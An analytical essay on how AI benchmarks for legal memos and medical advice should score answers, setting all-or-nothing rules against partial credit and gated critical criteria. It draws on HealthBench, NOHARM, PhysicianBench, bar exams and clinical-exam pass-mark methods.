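A lawyer can keep improving a memo on a company purchase, but good analysis elsewhere doesn't make up for missing a liability that ruins the deal. Grupen and colleagues defend all-or-nothing scoring in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark for this reason. They argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete".

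The argument for all-or-nothing scoring is strongest when somebody will rely on the memo as it stands. Suppose a company wants to buy a software firm for $50 million, and the memo lists eight of the ten risks. Those eight could cost $3 million in total, so the company goes ahead. One of the two missing risks is that the firm's largest customer, which provides 40% of its revenue, can leave if the owner changes. The company has made a bad decision by relying on the memo, even though everything in it is correct.

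The eight findings also give no hint of the other two, so a partner who suspects a gap has to read the contracts again.

Partial credit can also reward the wrong improvements. If a developer trains an agent to get more dates and headings right, its average score rises even if it overlooks as many liabilities as before. Under all-pass scoring, a memo that overlooks a required liability still fails, even if its dates and headings are right.

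### The case for degrees

However, Grupen and colleagues expect lawyers to check the work they delegate to agents, so the agents in this benchmark don't write final advice. In the Crestview task, for example, the partner asks for a draft that is ready for review. If a good draft had one gap, a partner would normally add the missing paragraph rather than throw the draft away.

The argument for the all-pass rule also addresses only missed risks, but Harvey's rubrics include details such as citations and formatting, and a memo fails if it gets any of them wrong. The eight-of-ten example is a good reason to fail a memo that misses a serious risk, but not one that finds all ten and leaves out a heading.

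Competent lawyers also disagree about what a good answer must contain. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had rubrics for legal and financial questions reviewed by independent experts, who agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The median law rubric has 17 criteria, so if disagreements were independent, a reviewer would accept all of them only 34% of the time (0.939¹⁷). The real share is probably higher, because disagreements tend to cluster in the same rubrics. Still, under an all-pass rule, one disputed criterion can fail an answer that another expert would accept.

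Harvey can reply that many of its criteria concern facts planted in the files, which leave less room for disagreement. A reader can tell from the contract, for example, whether a licence stops being exclusive after a sale. But the rubrics also grade judgments about how severe that is for the buyer and what the buyer should do about it.

Finally, a near miss and a useless draft both fail under all-pass scoring, so developers can learn little from the score. Grupen and colleagues themselves suggest using the individual criteria as rewards when training agents.

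### Two memos under three rules

There are three basic ways to turn the verdicts on a memo into a mark:

- A conjunctive rule, such as Harvey's all-pass rule, requires the memo to meet every criterion.
- A compensatory rule adds up points, so strengths can offset weaknesses.
- A gated rule requires the memo to meet every critical criterion and then grades the rest.

Suppose a rubric for a deal memo has 20 criteria. Four require the memo to identify a critical risk, and the other 16 cover useful but minor details, such as the right clause number. Memo A misses one critical risk but meets every other criterion. Memo B identifies all four critical risks but misses five minor criteria.

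| Rule | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Fail | Fail |
| Compensatory, one point per criterion | 95% | 75% |
| Compensatory, 10 points per critical risk and one for each other criterion | 82% | 91% |
| Gated | 0% | 69% |

Most supervising lawyers would presumably prefer memo B. The partner can correct a clause number when she checks the memo against the contract, but she can't tell from reading memo A that a risk is missing. The conjunctive rule gives both memos the same score, and equal points rank memo A above memo B.

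Weighting the criteria puts memo B ahead only if a critical risk is worth more than five minor criteria. If the critical risk is worth eight points and each minor criterion three, memo A wins again, because it loses eight points for the missing risk while memo B loses 15 for its five minor faults. Whatever the weights, enough minor faults will outweigh a critical one, which the gated rule prevents.

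The partner's preference has exceptions. If she negotiated the contract whose risk memo A omits, she would notice the gap at once, and memo A would be the easier one to fix.

The gated rule has a problem too, because it gives memo A the same zero as a blank page. Publishers can solve this by reporting two numbers for each memo. Memo A would get three out of four on critical risks and 100% on the rest, and memo B would get four out of four and 69%. A partner could then see what kind of repair each memo needs, and a developer could see what to work on.

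The number of criteria in the gate matters as much as having a gate at all. An agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, and independent misses, would meet all 57 in the Crestview rubric only 12% of the time. If the gate contained just nine criteria, one for spotting each legal issue, the agent would pass it 71% of the time. But labeling half of the criteria critical would bring back most of the harshness of all-pass scoring.

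Some financial benchmarks already combine these approaches. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, lists Finance Agent v2, which uses weighted checks with "dealbreakers" and reports both partial credit and an all-pass rate. The survey also lists FrontierFinance, which reports results for all criteria and for the must-have criteria alone.

A gated rule with both numbers published seems best for drafts that a lawyer will review. An all-or-nothing rule makes sense for a document that takes effect without further review, such as a court filing sent just before the deadline, as long as every criterion is necessary.

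### How other legal evaluations score

Most other evaluations of legal work, including Harvey's earlier benchmark, let a response's strengths offset its faults. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) describes short tasks, such as drafting board resolutions, based on the time entries lawyers use for billing. A response earns points for each requirement it meets, weighted by the requirement's importance, and loses points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

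PRBench, from the AI data company Scale AI, has 500 legal questions and 600 financial ones. Professionals based the questions on their own work and on what clients ask them, and the model answers in a chat. *$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 400 tasks, 80 of them in law, split evenly between a Chinese set and an international one. Senior professionals estimated that these law tasks would take 26 to 31 hours each on average.

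Vals AI's legal AI report, *VLAIR*, compares AI products with practising lawyers. Its October 2025 edition used 200 US legal research questions, which the lawyers answered without generative AI.

The table sets these beside the essays in the Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states have used in recent years to license lawyers.

| Evaluation | Scale | Who set the weights | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
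| BigLaw Bench | Points minus penalties, as a share of available points | Harvey's research team | 74% for Harvey's own models in 2024 |
| PRBench, law | Each criterion worth −10 to +10 | The experts who wrote the tasks | Top score of 50%, or 37% on the hardest half |
| $OneMillion-Bench, law | Each criterion worth −20 to +10 | Experts in the field | Top scores of 59.5% (international) and 60.9% (Chinese), with web search |
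| Vals legal research report | Accuracy 50%, sources 40%, presentation 10% | Vals AI, after feedback from the industry | AI products 74–78%, lawyers 69% |
| US bar essays | Usually a six-point scale for each essay | Bar examiners | Essay marks count towards a total with a single pass mark |

The same percentage can mean different things in these evaluations. Harvey interpreted its 2024 score as the share of a lawyer-quality work product that the model completes. Grupen and colleagues reject that interpretation for the newer benchmark. The two positions are compatible if the older tasks are easier to divide into parts that are useful separately.

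PRBench comes closest to having a gate, meaning a set of criteria an answer must meet to pass. Its experts sorted each criterion by importance before choosing its exact weight. Criteria worth eight to ten points are "critically important" and together define the minimum acceptable answer. But the overall score lets an answer make up for missing one of these by meeting several less important criteria. Anyone with the verdicts on each criterion could instead fail every answer that misses a critical one.

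$OneMillion-Bench uses large penalties to limit such trade-offs. In a task on the Nigerian president's power to set up a tribunal, an answer gains ten points for citing the right section of the constitution and loses three for an irrelevant passage on security agencies. Penalties for the most serious faults can reach 20 points. An answer that earns 70 of a rubric's 80 positive points scores 88%, but one 20-point penalty reduces that to 63%.

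Yang and colleagues also count the answers that score at least 70%, which they treat as the minimum professional standard. Across all five fields, many models averaged 45% to 50% but passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks, so their answers were often partly successful. But an answer can score 70% while missing a critical point, so this pass rate is also compensatory and doesn't measure the same thing as Harvey's.

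The task selection also lowers scores. Yang and colleagues kept a task only if several leading agents failed to reach the pass mark when the task's author first tested it. The results for $OneMillion-Bench and PRBench also predate the current models, so they are more informative about the scoring methods than about what AI can do in law now.

### When lawyers take the same test

The Vals study shows how a scoring rule can affect a comparison between AI and people. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. All four AI products had higher average scores than the lawyers, but the lawyers received fewer zeros and more often earned partial credit for correct but incomplete answers.

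Vals AI thinks this is because the lawyers tended to write short, direct answers that left out some elements of the reference answers. Giving credit only for complete answers would probably have put the lawyers further behind, while counting only complete failures would have put them ahead. Two of the products returned no answer to a few questions because of technical problems, so some of the products' failures had nothing to do with legal reasoning.

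Accuracy counts for half of the total score, so an answer that gets the law wrong could in principle score 50% for valid sources and clear presentation. A client would be unlikely to find such an answer half as useful as a correct one. A gated version would give points for sources and presentation only if the answer were accurate.

Vals AI reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. Where the lawyers did better, their average lead was nine points. Together, these figures would imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, but the published averages differ by only five to nine. Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way, or one of them is wrong.

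An earlier Vals study, from February 2025, tested AI products from four vendors on seven kinds of task, including summarising documents and marking changes to contracts. According to the press release on LexBlog (2025), lawyers beat all the AI tools on two, tied on one and lost on four.

Bar examiners don't demand perfection from people either. On the Uniform Bar Examination, multiple-choice questions count for 50% of the total score, essays for 30%, and two longer practical tasks for 20%. Candidates pass or fail on that total, so someone who overlooks an issue in one essay can make up for it elsewhere. States typically set the pass mark between 260 and 270 out of 400.

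This shows that lawyers regularly combine graded marks with a pass-or-fail decision, so a benchmark can use both. It doesn't prove that Harvey's rule is too strict, because a licence certifies that someone is competent enough to start practising, usually with supervision, while a client needs the memo she receives to be right.

### Do graded rubrics recognise better work?

Replacing an all-pass rate with an average score helps only if the score rises when the work gets better. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 experienced lawyers and 30 BigLaw Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task, each at a different intended level of quality set by instructions on matters such as depth, precision and judgment. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three answers with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs.

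When the lawyers compared answers directly, they favoured the better one 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores favoured it only 54.2% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Rubric scoring also took longer, at a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation against 1.9 minutes for a comparison.

One reason may be that the rubrics mostly list what an answer must contain. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the results were ties. A memo with deeper reasoning scores no higher on a criterion than a simpler one that also mentions the required point.

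Penalties can work against better answers. When GPT-5.4 graded the answers with the same rubrics, the higher-quality ones earned more points but also lost more, and the deductions cancelled out much of the difference. Removing the penalties made GPT-5.4's scores follow the intended order much better, but it made little difference for the human graders.

The advantage of direct comparison is less clear than the headline figures suggest, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues ran another 300 comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the advantage over chance. Without that part, the success rate would be about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. But favoring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since a thorough legal answer often needs more space to cover exceptions.

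The study also measured how much lawyers disagree. A lawyer's choice between two quality levels matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Trials of AI-assisted legal work

Graded marks have also helped researchers measure how AI affects the work of people who use it. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most.

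Pass-or-fail scoring could have hidden or exaggerated this pattern, depending on the pass mark. Suppose five students score 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85 without AI, and 60, 63, 67, 75 and 85 with it. Their average rises from 65 to 70. If the pass mark is 60, the pass rate rises from 60% to 100%, but if it is 70, the pass rate stays at 40% and AI appears to make no difference to quality.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a similar trial with newer tools. Law students completed six tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal product that retrieves sources), or without AI. This time both tools clearly improved the quality of the work. Productivity, which combines quality and time, rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

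Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also invented some material, while those who used Vincent AI invented about as much as students without AI. If the graders had failed every memo that contained invented material, they would have recorded the harm from o1-preview but not the better analysis. With a lenient pass mark, they might have recorded neither. A supervising lawyer would want to know about both, because she could keep the analysis and check every source.

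### Who builds the tests

Most of the organisations behind these evaluations have a commercial interest in the results. Harvey's models came first in BigLaw Bench in 2024, on tasks and weights that Harvey had chosen. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 60% to 90% by February 2026. A law firm could then reasonably have questioned paying for a specialised product as well.

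Three months later, Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark, where the top score was initially 7.1%. The new tasks are longer and harder, so the scoring rule explains only part of the drop. Low scores leave a legal AI company plenty of room to show that its own agents do better, though nothing suggests that Harvey chose the rule for commercial reasons.

Alexander (2026) argues in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that scores based only on yes-or-no criteria can hide failures in legal work. He works for Thomson Reuters, which has an interest in the results because the article reports how the company's own product, CoCounsel, performed on the company's own benchmark.

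Vals AI doesn't sell a legal assistant, but at least one participant in its research study is also its customer. Vendors can withdraw before publication. LawSites' *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis withdrew from most of the first study after the report was written. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part in the second study and then didn't want its results published.

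Withdrawals can make AI products look better as a group. If five products score 80%, 78%, 74%, 60% and 55%, and the two weakest withdraw, the published average is 77% instead of 69%. Nobody outside the study knows whether the products that withdrew from the Vals reports had low scores, but a vendor with a high score has little reason to withdraw.

Elevate's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025) questions whether the first Vals study's method justified headlines that AI is better than humans. Elevate sells legal services, so it too has a stake in the question. Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI supported JudgmentBench, and each had an employee among the paper's authors. But the main finding is unflattering to Harvey's rubrics, so Harvey's involvement is little reason to doubt it.

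When BigLaw Bench came out, Neil Cameron, an analyst quoted in Legal IT Insider's *The Gen AI LLM benchmarking war starts here*, said that law firms badly needed a non-partisan benchmark for the whole industry. In the meantime, a firm can decide for itself how to score legal work. Harvey has published many of its tasks and rubrics, so the firm's lawyers could mark the criteria they consider critical, run the agents they are thinking of buying, and count how many memos meet all of those criteria.

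## Should medical work be scored all or nothing, or by degrees?

OpenAI's HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark, gives partial credit, and a reply can lose points as well as earn them, although medicine seems to call for an all-or-nothing rule. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain may act on the reply at once, whereas a partner can correct an agent's memo before the client sees it.

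### How HealthBench scores a reply

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to TechRound, 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten criteria per conversation. The model writes the next reply in a conversation, and an AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points go to things a good reply contains. Negative points go to faults, so a reply that "meets" such a criterion loses points. The score is

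(points earned − points lost) / total of all positive points

Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight and his left arm has ached for an hour. The rubric has four criteria, and two models reply.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges him to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that the cause could be his heart | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks which medicines he takes | +5 | No | Yes |
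| Gives a wrong dose of aspirin | −8 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | 9/22 = 41% | 12/22 = 55% |

Reply B scores higher, although it leaves a man with a possible heart attack at home. The wrong dose in reply A could harm him too, but an ambulance crew would be on its way. The main objection to partial credit in medicine is that points for explaining and asking good questions can outweigh the one piece of advice a patient's life may depend on.

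An all-or-nothing rule would fail both replies. It would also fail a third reply that advised calling an ambulance, explained the danger and gave no wrong dose, but did not ask about his medicines. Digital Health Insights describes a real HealthBench reply about an unresponsive neighbour. The reply opened with clear advice to call the emergency services and scored 77%, so a reply that gets the vital point right can still be well short of full marks.

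### Can better rules fix the ranking?

The simplest fix is to give calling the ambulance more weight. If it were worth *w* points, reply A would score (*w* − 1)/(*w* + 12) and reply B 12/(*w* + 12), so A would score higher once *w* exceeded 13. But a HealthBench criterion can be worth at most 10 points, and enough minor criteria can outweigh a vital one whatever its weight, as with the legal memos.

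A rubric can instead make some criteria compulsory, like the gate for critical risks in a legal memo. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, adds and subtracts weighted points much as HealthBench does, but any critical error sets the score to zero. If a wrong dose counted as critical, reply A would score zero. Reply B makes no false statement, so it would keep its 55% unless the rubric also listed the failure to call an ambulance as a critical error.

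The remaining option is to count serious failures separately. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) does this so that good marks elsewhere can't hide a disqualifying error. Its medical safety mark covers harmful statements, while other parts of the rubric cover omissions. By that standard, reply A is unsafe and reply B is safe.

Counting serious failures separately seems the best of these fixes, because nobody has to decide how many good explanations make up for a missed heart attack. But the count has to include omissions, and it requires a definition of serious failure.

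Another weakness of negative points is that the rubric's author has to foresee the error. The criterion about aspirin wouldn't catch a reply that invents a drug interaction. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into answers to 500 HealthBench questions, and found that the existing rubrics could miss clinically important errors. Extra criteria aimed at those errors caught more of them but also flagged some of the original answers, so it's hard to tell how much the new criteria improved the grading.

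Rubric writers can also penalize the same error twice. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists this redundancy among the flaws in medical rubrics. If two criteria each deducted eight points for the wrong dose, reply A's score would fall from 41% to 5%.

### Grading by how much harm an error could do

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark that measures harm in medical advice. Its 100 basic cases come from questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated every plausible action from 1 to 9. Actions rated 7 or higher belong in the advice, so leaving one out is a harm of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is a harm of commission. Errors are more serious the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale, and an error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

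Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four AI products that look up medical sources. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, a plan that recommends nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested.

A benchmark that penalises only harmful statements would miss most of these errors. It would also give a perfect safety score to a system that never says anything.

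The paper's main score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for seven actions. Omitting one of them would cause severe harm, omitting either of two others would cause moderate harm, and omitting any of the remaining four would cause mild harm. The weights add up to 44. A plan that leaves out only the most important action scores 20/44, or 45%, while a plan that leaves out all four minor ones scores 91%. With equal weights, the first plan would score 86% and the second 43%.

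Wu and colleagues chose the weights behind the 24 to 1 ratio because they kept the ranking of models stable. They didn't ask physicians how many mild errors are as bad as one severe one, so the ratio isn't a medical judgment. The rate of severe harm is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the weights.

The share of omissions may be somewhat too high, because the AI judge often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect in an answer to a specialist question. Still, the judge agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78).

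*IatroBench* (2026) scores the two kinds of harm separately and finds the same imbalance. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, at 0.79, but that result is somewhat suspect because Opus also did the scoring.

Doctors leave things out too. A later version of the NOHARM paper adds a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans with and without AI help. Their plans were better with help, but they often ignored the AI's good recommendations and still scored below leading models working alone. Some of those omissions would presumably have harmed patients, though others may only show that busy doctors write short plans.

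### How often do physicians agree about a reply?

HealthBench's verdicts are less consistent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians giving verdicts at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

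The AI judge grades about as well as a physician. It agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of criterion, which is also the range for agreement between physicians. OpenAI reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for the judge, out of a possible 1. Macro F1 averages separate scores for met and unmet criteria, so a judge can't do well by passing everything.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked important context, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. Evaluators could therefore reduce disagreement a little by supplying the missing details, but then they couldn't test whether a model asks for them.

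### HealthBench Professional and the latest scores

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, in which clinicians ask the questions. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026). About a third of the tasks come from physicians who were trying to expose models' weaknesses, according to the Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they would in a random selection. A score on this test is therefore not a success rate for ordinary questions.

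At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version of it for clinicians scored 59.0. Physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI wrote the test and ran its own products on it, so the results call for caution. Still, if a doctor's careful answer earns less than half of the points, a score of 50% can't mean that half of the answer is wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), revised in late September, gives these scores out of 100:

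| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

HealthBench Hard contains only difficult conversations from HealthBench, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians have validated. The same model can therefore score 37 on one of OpenAI's four tests and 96 on another. OpenAI thinks noise will soon hide further progress on the original HealthBench, and it recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing leading models.

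All of these scores are adjusted for length. On the Professional test, each 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowered a score by 1.47 points. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. This adjustment can make comparisons with older scores misleading. In 2025, OpenAI reported 67.2 for GPT-5 on the original HealthBench, apparently without an adjustment. Astra's unadjusted score on that test is 56.9, but its replies there are short, so the gap isn't good evidence that models have become worse at medicine.

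HealthBench also has a measure of reliability called worst-of-*k*. The tester collects *k* replies to each conversation, keeps the lowest score, and averages these lowest scores over all conversations. If a model's four replies to one question score 80%, 75%, 70% and 15%, its average is 60% and its worst-of-4 score is 15%. Worst-of-*k* is a graded version of pass^*k*, and the two would be equal if every reply scored either 0% or 100%. The measure matters to patients because most will ask only once and can't tell whether they got a good reply.

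However, the lowest-scoring reply isn't always the most dangerous. If one model had written both replies to the man with chest pain, worst-of-2 would count the score for reply A, which advises calling an ambulance, and ignore the score for reply B.

### Agents that work in a patient's record

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses binary scoring. Agents work in a copy of an electronic health record system, where they look up results, prescribe medicines, order tests and write notes. Each of the 100 tasks has about seven checkpoints and takes 27 tool calls on average. An agent passes a task only if it completes the whole task.

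GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models in the May 2026 paper, passed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. If missed checkpoints were independent of each other, a 46.3% pass rate would mean the model met about 89% of the checkpoints. The actual share is probably lower, because an early error often makes the notes wrong too.

When Liu and colleagues compared the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, they found few outright wrong conclusions. More often, an agent was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Agents also frequently described the correct action in a note but never placed the order.

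Binary scoring makes sense when a prescription is written in a note but never ordered. The pharmacy can't dispense the medicine, so the nearly complete work doesn't help the patient. Binary scoring is harder to justify when a note omits a detail that the supervising physician would add on reading it. An evaluator could require every order to be correct and grade the notes by degrees.

Physicians checked that each task was clinically sound, but the published ranking has no human baseline.

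### Checklists and examiners' judgment

Medical schools have argued about the same choice for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students move through timed stations where they examine an actor playing a patient or carry out a procedure while an examiner watches. The examiner can tick off items on a checklist, give a global rating of the whole performance, or both.

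*Simulation-based training in asthma exacerbation for medical students* shows how a checklist and a global rating differ. Its checklist has 22 yes-or-no items, including seven on the physical examination, three on treatment and one on the diagnosis. If each item earns one point, a student who gets only the diagnosis wrong scores 95%. The global rating has six five-point scales, two of which, communication and humane care, have no section in the checklist.

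*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found that a checklist was less consistent than a global rating, even though a checklist leaves the examiner less to decide. The checklist had poor reliability, meaning that it didn't consistently separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. Its correlation with the global rating was only 0.19 across 144 candidates. The global rating also correlated more strongly with candidates' scores on a knowledge test (0.27, compared with 0.14 for the checklist), though both correlations are weak.

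Other studies favour checklists. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports an agreement coefficient of 0.99 between observers, where 1 is perfect. Scrubbing, gowning and gloving follow a fixed sequence, so an observer can easily see whether somebody has skipped a step. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, 45 physicians performed an ultrasound scan of the heart, and the checklist was more reliable than the global rating. But that checklist used a five-point scale for each item, rather than marking it as done or not done.

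*Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* examined two OSCEs in Saudi Arabia and found that checklist scores and global ratings mostly agreed, though how strongly varied from station to station. The exams had internal consistency of 0.85 and 0.81 out of 1, which means that students who did well in one part tended to do well in others.

So checklists seem to work best for fixed procedures. For work that calls for judgment, earlier research cited in the echocardiography study found that expert ratings were better at recognising growing competence. One likely reason is that an expert can reach the right diagnosis with fewer questions and lose points on a checklist for the ones she skipped.

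### Critical items

In some practical exams, certain steps are critical. A student who gives penicillin without asking about allergies fails the station, no matter how many other points she earns. Reply B would also fail if urging the man to call an ambulance were a critical step.

Examiners have good reason to use few such items, because one grading mistake on them can fail a flawless student, just as it can fail a flawless memo under an all-pass rule.

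### How to set a pass mark

When a score is a sum of points, someone still has to decide how many are enough to pass. Medical educators try not to pick a round number such as 60%, because 60% may be easy to reach on one exam and hard on another.

The Angoff method estimates the pass mark from the difficulty of the items. It works as follows:

1. A panel of examiners agrees on what a borderline candidate is like, meaning someone who is only just competent.
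2. Each examiner estimates, for every item, the chance that such a candidate would get it right.
3. Each examiner's estimates add up to the score that he or she expects from a borderline candidate.
4. The average of these expected scores is the pass mark.

The table gives an example with five items and three examiners.

| Item | Examiner 1 | Examiner 2 | Examiner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the pain began | 95% | 90% | 95% |
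| Asks about allergies | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Orders a heart tracing | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Asks about family history | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Explains the plan clearly | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| **Expected score out of 5** | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The pass mark is 3.7 out of 5, or 74%, so a student needs four items to pass. In many versions of the method, the examiners then discuss their differences, look at how real students did, and revise their estimates. The method's weakness is that examiners have to imagine the borderline candidate and may expect too much of her.

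Borderline regression uses real performances instead:

1. At each station, the examiner fills in the checklist and separately gives a global rating, such as 0 for a fail, 1 for borderline, 2 for a pass and 3 for good.
2. After the exam, a statistician fits a straight line that predicts students' checklist scores from their global ratings.
3. The score that the line predicts for a borderline rating becomes the pass mark for that station.
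4. The average of the station pass marks gives the pass mark for the exam.

If the line for one station is checklist score = 42 + 14 × rating, and a borderline performance is rated 1, the pass mark is 56%. A harder checklist would lower the line and therefore the pass mark. The method needs enough students to fit a dependable line, and examiners whose overall judgment is sound.

### A pass mark from doctors' own answers

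*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an AI benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Three-quarters met 14 or fewer, so a rule requiring all 30 would have failed nearly every doctor.

Zheng and colleagues set their threshold at 10. Answers below it earn nothing, and answers that meet *s* criteria, where *s* is at least 10, earn

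(*s* − 9) / 21

Under this rule, an answer that meets 10 of 30 criteria gets 5%, one that meets 20 gets 52%, and one that meets all 30 gets 100%. The 11 models in the test met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored between 17.8% and 32.9%.

The threshold of 10 criteria is stricter than it looks. The median physician's answer met nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would earn nothing. This is because the threshold is based on the average physician, whereas a borderline method would base it on answers that are only just acceptable. Zheng and colleagues don't present 10 as a safety limit. Their criteria all count equally, so an answer can pass even if it contains dangerous advice.

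### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The distinction between fixed procedures and judgment probably applies to AI agents too. A program can check whether an agent prescribed the right drug at the right dose, much as an observer can check whether a surgeon put on gloves in the right order. Scoring a treatment plan for a patient with several illnesses requires an expert's overall judgment as well as a checklist. For now, that expert should be a physician, because AI judges' overall ratings have agreed poorly with experts' ratings in other kinds of work.

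Borderline regression also needs little adaptation. Physicians could grade a few hundred AI replies with HealthBench's criteria and separately rate each one as unsafe, borderline, acceptable or good. A line fitted to the scores and ratings would show the score at which a reply is just good enough. OpenAI could then report how many replies reach that score, which can't be worked out from Astra's average of 64.7.

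Critical items are harder to transfer, because physicians have to agree on whether a reply meets them. HealthBench's criteria about emergency referrals are obvious candidates for critical items, but physicians disagreed on them in 25.8% of cases, slightly more often than on the criteria as a whole. A reply could therefore pass or fail depending on who graded it. Evaluators could treat an item as critical only if several physicians independently say it is, as NOHARM does. They would also need to word the item so that graders can apply it consistently.

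The reliability figures from medical schools don't apply to AI benchmarks, because they depend on how much the candidates differ. Students in one year may differ far more than the leading AI models do, so a checklist that separates novices from surgeons might miss the difference between GPT-6 Astra and its closest rival.

A pass also doesn't mean the same thing for an AI agent as for a medical student. An OSCE tests a student at a limited number of stations, and examiners infer that she can handle similar patients. That is reasonable partly because students learn in a similar order, so someone who can manage a complicated heart patient can almost certainly place a simple order. Agents have less predictable gaps, as the unplaced orders in PhysicianBench show. People evaluating agents therefore have to test more of the work directly, but they can also run the same case many times. A medical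 school can't do that with a student, because she would remember the case.

Even with a well-chosen pass mark, the rubric would still need a critical item for the ambulance. If the pass mark for the chest pain question were 50%, reply B would pass and reply A would fail.
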